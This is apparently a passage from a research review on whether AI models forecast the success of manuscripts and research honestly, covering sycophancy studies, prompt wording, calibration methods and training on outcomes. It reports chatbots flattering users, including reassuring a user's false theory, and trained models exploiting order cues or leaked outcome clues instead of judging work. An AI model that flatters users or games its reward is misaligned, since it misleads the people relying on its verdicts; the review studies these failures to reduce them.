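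The case shows that asking for honesty isn't always enough to get it. Because the fifty reassurances all came from the same chatbot, they were closer to one opinion than to fifty independent ones. Amanda Askell, who works on Claude's behavior at Anthropic, said in Hill and Freedman's article that chatbots in long conversations can have trouble recognizing that they have drifted into absurdity and correcting course.

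One case can't show how common such delusions are. Reporters look for extreme stories, and users whom a chatbot talks out of a bad theory rarely make the news. The case also can't show what Brooks would have believed without ChatGPT.

It also doesn't show that discoveries made with a chatbot are usually false. Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* (2026) reports that a group of physicists made a significant discovery with an advanced version of ChatGPT. One of them, Andrew Strominger, had been unimpressed by earlier versions because their answers sounded clever but didn't hold up under scrutiny. A chatbot can be enthusiastic about a real discovery or an imaginary one, so the user needs some other way to check.

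### What each kind of mistake costs

A false "ready" can waste a submission fee, months of waiting and sometimes the only chance with a particular gatekeeper. A false "not ready" can end a project that would have succeeded. How much each mistake matters depends on the cost of trying, C, the value of success, B, and the true chance of success, p:

expected gain from trying = p × B − C

Trying is worthwhile on average when p is greater than C/B. The table applies this to three people who each have a 10% chance of success, using invented amounts.

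| Decision | Cost of trying | Value of success | Break-even chance | Expected gain at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send a finished story to a magazine | $5 | $500 | 1% | $45 |
| Write a grant proposal | $7,500 | $100,000 | 7.5% | $2,500 |
| Quit a job to start a company | $80,000 | $400,000 | 20% | −$40,000 |

The story writer and the grant applicant should go ahead and the founder should not, although all three have the same chance of success. An assistant that told them all they had a 70% chance would harm only the founder, whose expected loss from going ahead is $40,000. Telling them 0.5% would save the founder from that mistake, but would cost the story writer an expected $45 and the grant applicant an expected $2,500. Overconfidence does little harm when trying is cheap, as does excessive pessimism when success would barely cover the cost.

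Often the alternative to submitting is to revise first. If revision costs R and raises the chance from p to p′, it pays when

(p′ − p) × B > R

Suppose the applicant has already written the grant proposal, and another $1,000 worth of work would raise its chance from 10% to 15%. The revision would add $5,000 in expected value. If the applicant skips it because an assistant called the proposal ready, they lose $4,000 in expected value, assuming the funder won't consider the proposal twice. For the $500 story, the same improvement would be worth only $25, too little to justify hours of further polishing. So whether a work is "ready" depends partly on what the author stands to gain.

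People are also more likely to discover that a verdict was too generous than that it was too harsh. An author who submits a novel too early usually gets a rejection, which is at least some evidence that the verdict was too generous, but one who shelves a good novel after a harsh verdict never learns that the verdict was wrong.

These calculations count a dollar lost as equal to a dollar gained, but someone who can't afford to lose $80,000 should want much better odds than 20% before quitting a job. The calculations also leave out what people learn by trying, which is one of the best reasons to encourage them.

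### Encouragement or candor?

A beginner's first novel may have almost no chance of publication, but writing it can help the author write a good fifth one. A verdict on the first book is weak evidence of the author's later prospects, and an author who gives up after hearing it will never write the others. Flattery could therefore benefit someone even when the forecast is wrong, if it keeps them working long enough to improve.

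Research on praise partly supports this. In *The Effects of Praise on Children's Intrinsic Motivation*, Henderlong and Lepper (2002) reviewed studies of children and adults and concluded that praise can raise motivation, lower it or leave it unchanged. In one experiment, undergraduates praised while solving puzzles spent longer on them and found them more interesting than students given neutral feedback. According to the review, praise works best when people believe it is sincere, credit their success to something they can control and see the standard as attainable.

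Praise can also backfire. Older children and adults who are praised for an easy task may infer that the person praising them thinks they have little ability. Praise can also make people's self-worth depend on doing well, which may leave them helpless when they later run into difficulties. A writer who has heard for months that a book is brilliant could be badly prepared for 30 rejections. But most of the experiments were short, and the review mainly concerns children. The review describes its discussion of insincere praise as largely speculative, because few researchers had studied it. It does cite evidence that adults have trouble recognizing insincere flattery of themselves, so inflated praise from an AI could motivate people at first.

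The argument for candor is that people usually ask for a forecast to help them decide something. An assistant rarely knows what a user would give up to spend a year on the work, how much money they can afford to lose, or how much they would enjoy the work even if it failed. If it raises the forecast to keep the user going, it makes the decision for them without that information. A user who knows that the chance of success is 3% can still choose to continue because they enjoy the work.

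However, candor only helps if the forecast is good. A model that judges harshly but can't distinguish strong work from weak work is no more honest than one that flatters. When a model can't tell them apart, the candid answer is a forecast close to the base rate of success.

Encouragement doesn't require an inflated forecast, so the two sides disagree less than they seem to. Henderlong and Lepper distinguish praise, which evaluates what someone has done, from encouragement such as "You can do it!", which is about what they might do next and often follows a poor result. An assistant could tell a novelist that the dialogue is much better than in the last draft, that about 1 in 50 comparable manuscripts finds an agent, and that a tighter opening is worth trying. The two sides still disagree about people who would quit if they heard the true number, and the experiments on praise don't show how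 many of those people would be better off continuing.

### Can a reply be warm and accurate?

Some evidence suggests that a warm tone does little harm by itself. In one of Cheng and colleagues' experiments, 804 people read replies that were either friendly and human-like or neutral and machine-like. The tone made no significant difference to how right people thought they were or how willing they were to make amends, but whether the reply endorsed their behavior did.

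*FIGS* (2026) shows that tone and verdict can vary separately. It includes 50 pairs of replies with the same warm opening and reasoning, but one reply in each pair endorses the user and the other reaches the conclusion the facts support. Automated scores don't always reflect this difference. A scoring method from ELEPHANT flagged one reply as sycophantic even though, after some sympathy, it told the user they had done real harm by calling a job candidate a shoo-in. A developer who relied on such a score might make an assistant colder without making it more honest.

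Training a model to be warm may make it less accurate. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) retrained five models on conversations with the replies rewritten in a friendlier style. The models' error rate on factual questions rose by 7.4 percentage points on average, and by 11 points when users stated a wrong belief. Retraining three of the models on a cold, direct version of the same conversations caused little or no loss of accuracy. Instructing models to be warm, without retraining them, had smaller and less consistent effects.

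The cause is in dispute. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) attributes much of the damage from this kind of training to the training conversations themselves, not to rewriting them to be warmer. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the cold models' results. The paper also found that rewarding a model for empathy weakened its recall of facts, so developers can't assume that making a model warmer will leave its accuracy intact.

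None of these experiments involved estimating the chance that a piece of work would succeed. In Ibrahim and colleagues' tests, the gap between the warm models and the originals grew to 11.9 points when users said they were sad. If the results carry over to such estimates, an author who asks a warm assistant about a manuscript just after a painful rejection might get an especially unreliable answer.

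## Which ways of asking and rescaling make a verdict more accurate?

Users can't retrain a commercial assistant, but they can control what it reads before it answers and rescale its score into a probability afterward. Most prompt experiments have measured tone or agreement with the user, not whether the verdict came true. Researchers have tested rescaling against real decisions, but mainly at one conference.

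### Naming the venue and asking for a probability

If the prompt gives the venue and its base rate, the model has a starting point that it may not work out for itself, and the user has a way to judge the answer. At a journal that accepts 10% of submissions, the starting odds are 1 to 9. A strength that is twice as common among accepted papers as among rejected ones raises the odds to 2 to 9, or an 18% chance. A 70% chance would require strengths about 21 times as common among accepted papers as among rejected ones, so a user who gets that answer can reasonably ask what those strengths are.

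A user who asks for a probability instead of an opinion gets an answer they can average, compare and check later, but asking this way doesn't make the number accurate. The open models that overrated conference papers also rated their own confidence at 8 or 9 out of 10, however wrong they were. A model might also just repeat the base rate for every manuscript. Georgantas's one-paragraph prompt, which named ICLR, produced good rankings of papers, but that doesn't show how much naming the conference helped.

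### Leaving out what the author hopes to hear

In *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute tested whether models flatter less when users ask questions instead of making statements. They wrote 40 debatable yes-or-no questions and turned each into ten statements of the same claim, such as one beginning "I am convinced that...". Two AI graders scored replies from GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 for sycophancy from 0 to 15. Replies to questions scored near zero, and replies to statements scored about 3.6 points higher (24% of the scale). More confident statements drew more sycophantic replies.

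Rewriting a statement as a question also worked better than telling the model not to be sycophantic. The instruction lowered sycophancy by 0.62 on the study's statistical scale, compared with 0.97 when the model rephrased the statement as a question before answering and 1.68 when a separate model did the rephrasing.

Some of this benefit may come from how the graders measured sycophancy. They counted agreement with the user's preferences, and a plain question doesn't reveal any. The questions were about hobbies, relationships and health. The UK AI Security Institute's *Ask Don't Tell* summary notes that they had no clear correct answer, so the study can't show that asking a question leads to better forecasts.

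A question can still reveal the answer the user wants. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, asked 106 models about 20 personal decisions, such as job offers and cat names. Despite its title, the study did not ask about papers. Adding "I've settled on Luna" before asking whether Luna was the better name raised agreement by 24 percentage points on average, with increases in 105 of the models. Ending with "maybe?" drew about 27 points more agreement than ending with "right?", which many newer models resisted.

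The choice of neutral wording also mattered. Models said yes to "Is Luna the better choice?" 48% of the time and to "Should I go with Luna?" 71% of the time. Each model answered about both options, so with the second wording it often approved both. "Should I submit this?" may similarly get a yes for most manuscripts, because submitting can be reasonable even when rejection is likely.

The safest way to avoid sycophancy is to ask without expressing a view, because sounding unsure doesn't reliably prevent it. Tentative wording increased agreement in Parikh's study, but *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* found that hesitant claims swayed 14 open models the least on factual questions. The same models were swayed most by claims that began "we think", which cut their accuracy by 29 percentage points when the claim was wrong.

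### Hiding whose work it is

Models are bad at ignoring what they have read, so an author can't rely on telling the assistant to ignore who wrote the manuscript. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4.1 and a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, both sides of 60 disputes and changed only which side was the user's. The average effect of this change on GPT-4.1 was large enough to move its chance of siding with someone from 1% to 99%.

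Telling GPT-4.1 to ignore which side was the user's, or to answer as if it didn't know, reduced its bias toward that side without removing it. Telling it not to be sycophantic made it favor the other side. The same instructions barely helped Qwen. In a related test on race and gender, the models answered from a version of the case without those details, but in the same conversation where they had already seen them. This moved their answers further from what they would have said if they had never seen the details.

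A new conversation avoids this problem because the model never sees the information. It helps to turn off any memory feature, remove names and give the work a neutral label, such as "Manuscript D". It is better not to paste the blind verdict back into the original conversation. Christian and Mazor showed GPT-4.1 the answer from a copy of itself that didn't know which side was the user's. GPT-4.1 accepted that answer 83% of the time when the answer favored the user and 76% of the time when it didn't.

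Hiding ownership doesn't correct a model's general leniency.

### Telling the model to be honest or harsh

Instructions against sycophancy can reduce praise for creative work, but no single wording does so reliably. In October 2026, *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* reported how often two small open models gave positive feedback with and without such instructions. The gentle instruction was to consider whether the user was right before agreeing, and the firm one was to put truth above approval and state flaws clearly.

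| Model and type of work | No instruction | Gentle | Firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, poems | 46% | 29% | 46% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, poems | 43% | 36% | 11% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, arguments | 55% | 14% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, arguments | 50% | 27% | 32% |

The gentle instruction worked better on Llama's feedback about poems, and the firm one worked better on Qwen's. Judging by the percentages, there were probably only 28 poems, so the drop from 46% to 29% would be five poems. The test also didn't measure whether the poems deserved praise, so less positive feedback was not necessarily more accurate.

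As a side effect, the gentle instruction cut Llama's accuracy on a broad test of academic knowledge from 57% to 36%, and the firm one cut Qwen's from 68% to 52%. The instructions also made newer commercial models less willing to accept claims from both the user and reliable sources. If an author adds such an instruction, the model might therefore also give less weight to a base rate in the prompt.

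Telling a model to be harsh can simply lower every score. When Demetrio and colleagues asked for negative reviews, their GPT-4o reviewer went from passing almost every paper to failing all of them.

A prompt can improve the ranking only if it changes some scores more than others, for example by helping the model detect flaws. In Alharbi's study, models detected almost twice as many planted errors when prompted to check claims against the evidence, so a specific request like that seems more promising than "be brutal".

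Instructions that aren't about strictness can also shift the scores. Macharla Vasu and colleagues replaced their standard reviewing prompt with a shorter one that gave substantial weight to writing style. On the same 126 papers, Gemini 3.5 Flash's average score rose by about 1.6 points out of 10, while GPT-5.5's rose by less than half a point. Scores can therefore be compared only when they come from the same model and the same prompt.

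### Asking more than once

A model's score varies from one run to the next, and averaging several runs reduces this random part. If the random error has a standard deviation of r and all the runs share an error of s, the typical error of an average of n runs is

√(s² + r²/n)

Averaging ten runs can make a model's score much steadier but only slightly more accurate, because averaging doesn't remove a consistent bias. Gemini 3.5 Flash's scores for the same paper had a standard deviation of 1.24 points. If it also overrated a particular paper by 2 points on average, one run would have a typical error of 2.35 points and the average of ten runs would have a typical error of 2.04. A thousand runs would still leave an error of about 2 points.

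Averaging scores across several wordings of the prompt also reduces errors that depend on the wording, and averaging across several models reduces errors specific to one model. Neither removes an error that all the models share. For example, all six models that Macharla Vasu and colleagues tested gave lower scores to cautiously worded papers, so averaging their scores would keep that penalty.

### Comparing the work with other works

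In one large test, AI did better when it scored research papers individually than when it compared them in pairs, although people often find comparisons easier. Oderbolz and Hafner (2026) report the test in *Kurate Paper Rankings*, an evaluation of Kurate, a service that uses language models to rank research papers. Their firm, Swiss Economics, did the work for a client it doesn't name. The report recommends Kurate as a screening tool, so a commercial interest may have influenced its conclusions.

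Kurate ranked 3,854 submissions to ICLR 2026 in two ways. In one, the models scored each paper from 0 to 10 in steps of 0.1. In the other, they judged each paper against 30 randomly chosen others and picked the better one in each pair. The researchers compared both rankings with one based on the conference's decisions and reviewers' scores.

| Method | Rank correlation with decisions and reviewers' scores |
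|---|---|
| Individual scores | 0.71 |
| Share of comparisons won | 0.55 |
| One human reviewer's score | 0.68 |

The reviewer had an advantage because their score could influence the decision. The gap between Kurate's two methods is more informative because both used the same papers and standard. Restricting comparisons to papers on the same topic didn't help, so mismatched topics don't explain the gap. Kurate's prompts for the two tasks may differ in quality, so the result doesn't prove that comparisons are always worse.

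In the same test, comparisons became noticeably more accurate as the number of opponents rose from 5 to 10, but improved little after 15. By then, most of the remaining error came from something other than too few comparisons.

Comparison is still useful when the author knows what happened to the other works. An author can have the model score their work and past submissions to the same venue, using the same prompt, and see how many of the submissions with similar scores succeeded. If the model overrates all the works equally, the inflation doesn't affect the comparison.

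The set of similar submissions must include failures, because a collection of published papers doesn't show what rejected ones look like. It should also use the submitted versions, since published papers have often improved in response to reviews. The decisions should be more recent than the model's training data, so that the model can't have seen them in training. Small sets give only rough answers. If 5 of 20 similar submissions succeeded, the observed rate is 25%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 49%.

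### Turning scores into probabilities

Two standard recalibration methods turn a set of past scores with known outcomes into a formula or a lookup table. Suppose an assistant has scored 80 past submissions to one journal, 20 at each score from 6 to 9, and the journal accepted 24 of the 80.

| AI score | Accepted | Observed rate | Platt scaling | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 of 20 | 10% | 11% | 10% |
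| 7 | 6 of 20 | 30% | 21% | 25% |
| 8 | 4 of 20 | 20% | 35% | 25% |
| 9 | 12 of 20 | 60% | 53% | 60% |

Platt scaling fits a smooth S-shaped curve, where S is the score and a and b are constants:

P(accept) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + bS))

A computer tries different values of a and b and keeps the pair that makes the recorded decisions most probable, here a = −6.467 and b = 0.732. For a new manuscript with a score of 8, a + bS is −0.611, and the formula gives a 35% chance of acceptance. Each extra point multiplies the odds of acceptance by about 2.1.

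Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score shouldn't mean a lower chance of acceptance. Wherever the observed acceptance rate falls as the score rises, the method merges the neighboring groups. The rate drops from 30% at a score of 7 to 20% at 8. Together those two groups had 10 acceptances out of 40, so both scores are now assigned a 25% chance. Merging continues until the rate never falls as the score rises.

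Reading the raw scores as percentages, with 6 meaning 60%, would give a Brier score of 0.39 on these submissions (lower is better). Giving every manuscript the overall rate of 30% would score 0.21, while Platt scaling scores 0.184 and isotonic regression 0.176. Isotonic regression scores best partly because it fits the data more closely, including random variation in a small sample. With only a few dozen outcomes, Platt scaling is usually safer.

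Neither method adds information about the manuscripts. Platt scaling keeps them in the same order as long as higher scores go with more acceptances, so the AUROC in the example stays at 0.71. Isotonic regression can change the AUROC slightly by creating ties, but it can't separate two manuscripts that the assistant gave the same score.

### Rescaled scores at ICLR

Macharla Vasu and colleagues used Platt scaling to convert three models' scores for 504 ICLR 2026 papers, half of them accepted, into probabilities of acceptance. They split the papers into five parts and forecast each part using a curve fitted to the other four, so no paper's own outcome affected its forecast. In these results from October 2026, all three models beat a constant forecast of 50%.

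| Forecast | Brier score | Improvement over the constant |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.215 | 14% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.238 | 5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.243 | 3% |
| Constant 50% | 0.250 | – |

The gains are small. A calibrated forecaster could match Claude's gain by giving half the papers a 69% chance of acceptance and the other half 31%. For GPT-5.5's gain, the equivalent chances are 58% and 42%. At ICLR's real acceptance rate, Claude's 69% and 31% would become about 45% and 15%. The standard error of GPT-5.5's gain is roughly half the gain itself, so the gain could be partly luck.

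The test also used only one conference in one year. An author would have to apply last year's curve to this year's submissions, which works less well if the reviewers or standards change. As with AIPR's scores, a curve from one venue may be wrong at another, even when adjusted for the base rate.

The curve is also specific to the model, since a 6 is a high score from GPT-5.5 but a low one from Qwen3-VL. Updating an assistant can therefore make its old curve useless.

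Few authors have enough outcomes to fit a curve, but journals, funders and literary agencies do, so they could offer authors much better forecasts than a general-purpose assistant can.

### Putting human reviewers on one scale

Human reviewers also use scores differently. *Position: Peer Review Should Be Calibrated via LLM Scoring*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), proposes detecting this by having a language model read a reviewer's comments and estimate the score they imply. The conference would compare this "anchor score" with the reviewer's actual score. If two reviewers describe similar strengths and weaknesses but give a 4 and an 8, the model might assign both reviews a 6. The organizers could then ask each reviewer to explain or revise the score, but people would still make the decision.

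This could make decisions less dependent on which reviewers a paper gets. The NIH experiment gives some support, since its reviewers differed in how they turned the number of weaknesses into a score. But the Norwegian funders' data suggest that correcting for general strictness would achieve little. The anchor scores could also introduce the model's biases into every review. The proposal's effect was estimated by simulation on ICLR reviews from 2023 to 2025, and a simulation can't show how real reviewers would respond.

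### A procedure for authors

The table puts the steps in order and shows what supports each one.

| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| 1. Choose a venue and a deadline, and look up the base rate. | Arithmetic |
| 2. Start a new conversation with memory off, and remove names and any sign of whose work it is. | Experiments on disputes, not on outcomes |
| 3. Ask a neutral question without expressing a view. | Experiments on agreement and sycophancy, not on outcomes |
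| 4. Ask for a score on a fine scale, using the same model and prompt each time. | Tested on real outcomes: such scores ranked ICLR papers well |
| 5. Repeat about five times and average. | Measured variation between runs, plus arithmetic |
| 6. Score past submissions to the same venue in the same way, including rejected ones. | Tested on real outcomes at ICLR |
| 7. Convert the score with Platt scaling, then adjust for the venue's base rate if the past submissions had a different success rate. | Platt scaling tested on real outcomes at ICLR; the adjustment is arithmetic |

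An author with no past outcomes can't do the last two steps and should stay close to the base rate. In the ICLR test, a favorable verdict from Claude Sonnet 4.6 roughly doubled a paper's odds of acceptance, and an unfavorable one roughly halved them. At a venue that accepts 10% of submissions, a paper's chance would be about 20% after a favorable verdict and about 5% after an unfavorable one. These figures come from machine learning papers, and the grant and finance studies suggest that an AI's verdict should often move the estimate less.

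## Can models be trained to forecast how work will fare?

Training can both correct a model's overconfidence and help it tell strong manuscripts from weak ones, because it changes how the model responds to the work. Rescaling its probabilities can only correct the overconfidence. Small models trained on past results beat much larger general-purpose ones at some narrow forecasting tasks, and rewarding accurate probabilities improves calibration. But most models trained to judge work have learned from published work, so there is little evidence about how well they would predict rejection.

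### Three training signals

Training on user approval rewards replies that users like, which is how assistants learn to praise. Users usually rate a reply long before anyone knows how the work fared, so this training can reward a hopeful forecast as much as an accurate one.

Training a model on experts' judgments rewards it for agreeing with people who know the field, so even a model that agreed with them perfectly would repeat their mistakes. *Decoupled Analysis-Judging* (2026), which presents a system for scoring creative work, shows that such training isn't always necessary. A model fine-tuned (trained further on examples) to score responses directly reached an agreement of 0.47 on a version of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses. The model reached 0.63 when it was fine-tuned on pairs of extracted evidence and scores instead. A system that extracted the evidence and then scored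 it reached 0.64 without fine-tuning.

Recorded outcomes are the closest match to what an author wants to know, but each one depends partly on luck. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) points out that a lucky guess can be right and a well-supported forecast wrong, so training on outcomes can reward bad reasoning.

### How the reward shapes the forecast

In reinforcement learning, a model tries many answers, each answer earns a number called a reward, and training makes the high-earning answers more common. Suppose that a paper's chance of acceptance, given everything the model can work out, is q. If the reward is 1 for correctly saying "accepted" or "rejected" and 0 otherwise, and the model says "accepted" a share s of the time, its average reward is

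sq + (1 − s)(1 − q) = (1 − q) + s(2q − 1)

This is a straight line in s, so if q is 60%, the reward keeps rising until the model says "accepted" every time, and if q is 40%, until it says "rejected" every time. Training therefore pushes the model toward certainty about a paper whose chances are close to even. Any confidence level the model states doesn't affect the reward, so training doesn't correct it.

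With a Brier reward, the model states a probability p and loses the squared error. By the same algebra as for the Brier score, the average reward is

−(p − q)² − q(1 − q)

which is highest when p = q. A logarithmic reward pays ln p if the paper is accepted and ln(1 − p) if it isn't, for an average of

q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p)

The slope of this curve is q/p − (1 − q)/(1 − p). It is positive when p is below q, zero at q and negative above it, so stating the true belief again gives the highest average reward. For a paper with a 60% chance of success, stating 60% gives an average Brier reward of −0.24, while stating 100% gives −0.40. Under the logarithmic reward, stating 100% leads to an infinite loss if the paper fails.

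Luck in individual decisions means the model needs more examples, but it doesn't change where either average peaks. Ordinary fine-tuning on labeled examples also uses the logarithmic reward, because it raises the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct label. It can therefore produce calibrated probabilities even if nobody aimed for them.

### Training for calibration

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added a Brier term to the usual reward for correct answers. The model gives an answer and its confidence c, and earns

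reward = y − (c − y)²

where y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. One might worry that the model would learn to give answers it knows are wrong, with zero confidence, to avoid the penalty. But an answer with a chance r of being right earns r − r(1 − r) = r² on average when the model is honest about its confidence, so the likeliest answer still pays best. A logarithmic penalty would not have this property. An honest answer with a 50% chance would earn −0.19, less than the 0 for a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence. The problem doesn't arise when a model forecasts a single fixed event, such as whether a journal will accept a paper.

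The team trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 20,000 factual questions, many of them with some of the necessary evidence removed. When rewarded only for correctness, the model answered 63.0% of test questions correctly. Its calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right, was 0.37. Since its confidence was also no better than chance at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.50), it must have claimed near certainty almost every time. With the Brier term added to the reward, accuracy was 62.1% and the calibration error was 0.03.

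The improvement carried over only partly to other kinds of questions. On six other sets, the average calibration error was 0.21 for the model trained with the Brier term, 0.46 for the one trained on correctness alone and 0.40 for the original model. A model that is well calibrated on factual questions could therefore be badly calibrated on manuscripts.

In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) used a Brier reward to train a 14-billion-parameter model on real events. The data were 10,000 questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events, and 100,000 automatically generated questions. They tested the average of seven forecasts on 1,265 later questions.

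| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| Trained model | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Polymarket prices | 0.151 | 0.043 |

Training closed about 40% of the gap in Brier score between the original model and the market. Three of the five authors work for Lightning Rod Labs, whose proprietary method generated the extra questions.

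The team also found that a good reward can still produce overconfidence if the training algorithm distorts it. A standard algorithm rescales the rewards so that their spread is the same on every question. Suppose an event has a 90% chance of happening. Forecasting 100% instead of 90% earns 0.01 more if the event happens and 0.19 less if it doesn't, so the average reward is lower. But if the algorithm compares just those two forecasts, rescaling makes the small gain count as much as the large loss. Since the gain is nine times as likely, training then favors 100%. With rescaling, 39.3% of the model's forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, compared with 7.9% without it. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) warns that long training on outcomes can also push forecasts toward the extremes. Turtel and colleagues showed the model each question only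 once, because it memorized the outcomes on repeated passes.

In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on about 52,000 questions generated from news articles, such as who would become prime minister of Ukraine. Rewarding accuracy alone hurt calibration, while a Brier reward alone made the model explore less on hard questions, so they combined the two. On events from May to August 2025, the trained model was competitive with much larger commercial models in both accuracy and calibration. When the team left hints of the answer in the training questions, the model got worse at forecasting.

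These studies show that training can make a model's probability estimates much more accurate. None of them had the model read a piece of work and predict a gatekeeper's decision.

### Training on research results

Other teams have trained models on research outcomes, though mostly to rank ideas. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs of AI research ideas, labeled by which idea did better in experiments. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) built 11,488 similar pairs from public leaderboards and used most of them to train an 8-billion-parameter model.

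*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured success by citations. It used 720,341 pairs of papers from the same field and period and rewarded the model for choosing the one with more citations. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (Gong, Li and Zhou, 2026) trained models to predict which of four tiers of journals had published a paper. The models read only a summary of the paper's research question and theory. Each of eight fields had its own models, trained on between 2,094 and 5,593 papers.

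| Study | Original model | Trained model | Strong untrained model | What the study tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | 51% | 77% | About the same as the original (o3) | Accuracy only |
| Mule and colleagues | 20% | 77% | 61% (GPT-5) | Accuracy only |
| Tong and colleagues, 30-billion-parameter model | 70% | 83% | 82% (GPT-5.4) | Accuracy only |
| Gong and colleagues, management papers | About 25% | 59% | 39% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | Accuracy and calibration |

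The first three studies counted an answer as correct only if the model picked the right item in both orders. Flipping a coin each time would score 25% under this rule, and always picking the first item would score 0%. Some of the improvement therefore comes from models learning to ignore the order rather than from better judgment. Wen and colleagues' conclusion that leading untrained models did no better than guessing may also be too harsh, since those models scored about 50%.

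Wen and colleagues' system also beat human experts, but on a small sample. It judged 29 of 45 pairs correctly, while the majority vote of five experts got 22 right. The team also tested the system on 33 pairs involving unpublished ideas, which rules out leakage. It got 21 right, a result that luck could explain.

Mule and colleagues' model lost its advantage outside its own subject. On leaderboards from other areas, such as speech synthesis, the directly fine-tuned version and GPT-5 both scored 46%. The main test also used ideas from the same years as the training data, so it didn't test whether the model could predict the future. When the team trained versions to explain their choices, it rewarded correct answers and correct formatting but not sound reasoning, and one version stopped giving reasons. Another called ideas better because they were "more recent", although the descriptions had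 no dates. Authors therefore can't rely on a trained model's explanation to show why it made its forecast.

Tong and colleagues' model beat GPT-5.4 by only about one percentage point on 1,000 pairs, which could be chance. Its improvement over the original model is more convincing. Accuracy rose from 72% to 83% on papers from 2025. Training on citations also improved the model's predictions of which of two ICLR submissions reviewers had scored higher, with accuracy rising from 77% to 88%.

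### What did the models learn about journals?

Gong and colleagues report some of the largest gains, and theirs is the only one of these four studies to test calibration. Their best models' accuracy at placing papers in the correct tier ranged from 55.0% in public administration to 85.5% in psychology. In management, 48 journal editors and editorial board members also rated the papers. Their majority vote was right on 42% of the papers that had no tie, while the best trained model was right on 59% of all the papers.

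The best-calibrated type of trained model had an average calibration error of 0.092 across the eight fields, compared with 0.626 for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 was right about 32% of the time, so it must have been about 95% confident on average. These confidences come from the probabilities the models gave to each label, not from chances stated in a reply. Among the tenth of predictions in which the trained models were most confident, 95% were correct.

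But another of their tests suggests that the general-purpose models were much better at ranking than these figures imply. When choosing the better of two management papers, GPT-5.2 was right 79% of the time, while GPT-4.1 was right 76% of the time before fine-tuning and 84% after. The models that weren't fine-tuned could often tell which paper came from the better journal, but they put the boundaries between tiers in the wrong places. Six of the 11 general-purpose models tested on management papers never used the lowest tier. Recalibrating those boundaries might therefore have achieved a good part of the improvement without fine-tuning.

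### Teaching a model an expert's taste in fiction

In *Creative Quality Alignment*, Zou and Xu (2026) tried to transfer expert judgment about fiction to a model with very little data. An interviewer questioned experts about narrative decisions until they had spelled out their reasoning, and Zou and Xu trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 100 of these explanations. The test used 20 pairs of options for what should happen next in a story and measured how much more strongly the story's constraints favored the better option than the worse one.

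The average margin rose from 14.4 to 23.9, with no clear change on 20 factual pairs. The evidence is weak because Zou and Xu checked seven stages of training and chose which one to report based partly on its p-value of 0.041. Only one other stage had a p-value below the usual threshold of 0.05. The margin also measures how strongly the model favored the better options, not how many pairs it got right.

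Zou and Xu use "calibration" to mean that the model's word probabilities became more sensitive to the story. They didn't test stated chances of success, human ratings or publication, and they postponed a comparison with leading commercial models. At most, the result suggests that a few expert explanations can shift a small model's preferences about fiction, but it doesn't show that the model can predict which stories an editor will buy.

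### What past decisions leave out

Most gatekeepers keep rejected work secret, so researchers train models on the data they can get. Gong and colleagues trained theirs on papers from good and bad journals, but not on papers that every journal rejected. Such a model can estimate which tier a published paper belongs in, but its training data provides no basis for estimating the chance that a new manuscript will be published at all. Journals and funders could train models on their own archives, or let researchers do so in a secure environment like the one used for the UK grant study.

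Accepted work can also reveal its outcome in ways that a new submission doesn't. The final version of a paper may thank the journal's referees, for example, and a model trained on final versions could learn to use such clues. *AlphaBet* (2026), which trains a forecasting system with a Brier reward, proves that honest probabilities maximize the reward as long as no information about the outcome leaks into the input. Training on manuscripts as first submitted would remove the most obvious leaks.

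Outcomes can take years, especially citations and decisions at slow journals. Developers can use an earlier substitute, such as a market price for a world event or reviewers' average scores for a paper. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu et al., 2026) describes a trade-off between market prices, which may be biased, and final outcomes, which are noisier.

Waiting for the final outcome can leave a model with outdated training data, because standards change. Gong and colleagues trained one model on management papers from 2015 to 2020 and tested it on papers published after June 2025. Its accuracy was 47%, compared with 58% for the same model trained on recent papers, and it predicted the top tier about 50% too often. The older decisions still helped it judge papers, but its predictions reflected a lower standard than journals now apply.

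A model may also learn which topics and authors succeed instead of what makes work good. Wen and colleagues tested for reliance on prestige by adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas, and accuracy barely changed. Tong and colleagues compared papers linked to the same faculty member and, in a separate test, papers on closely matched topics. Training still improved accuracy by 8 to 12 percentage points, so prestige and topic can't explain all of the gain.

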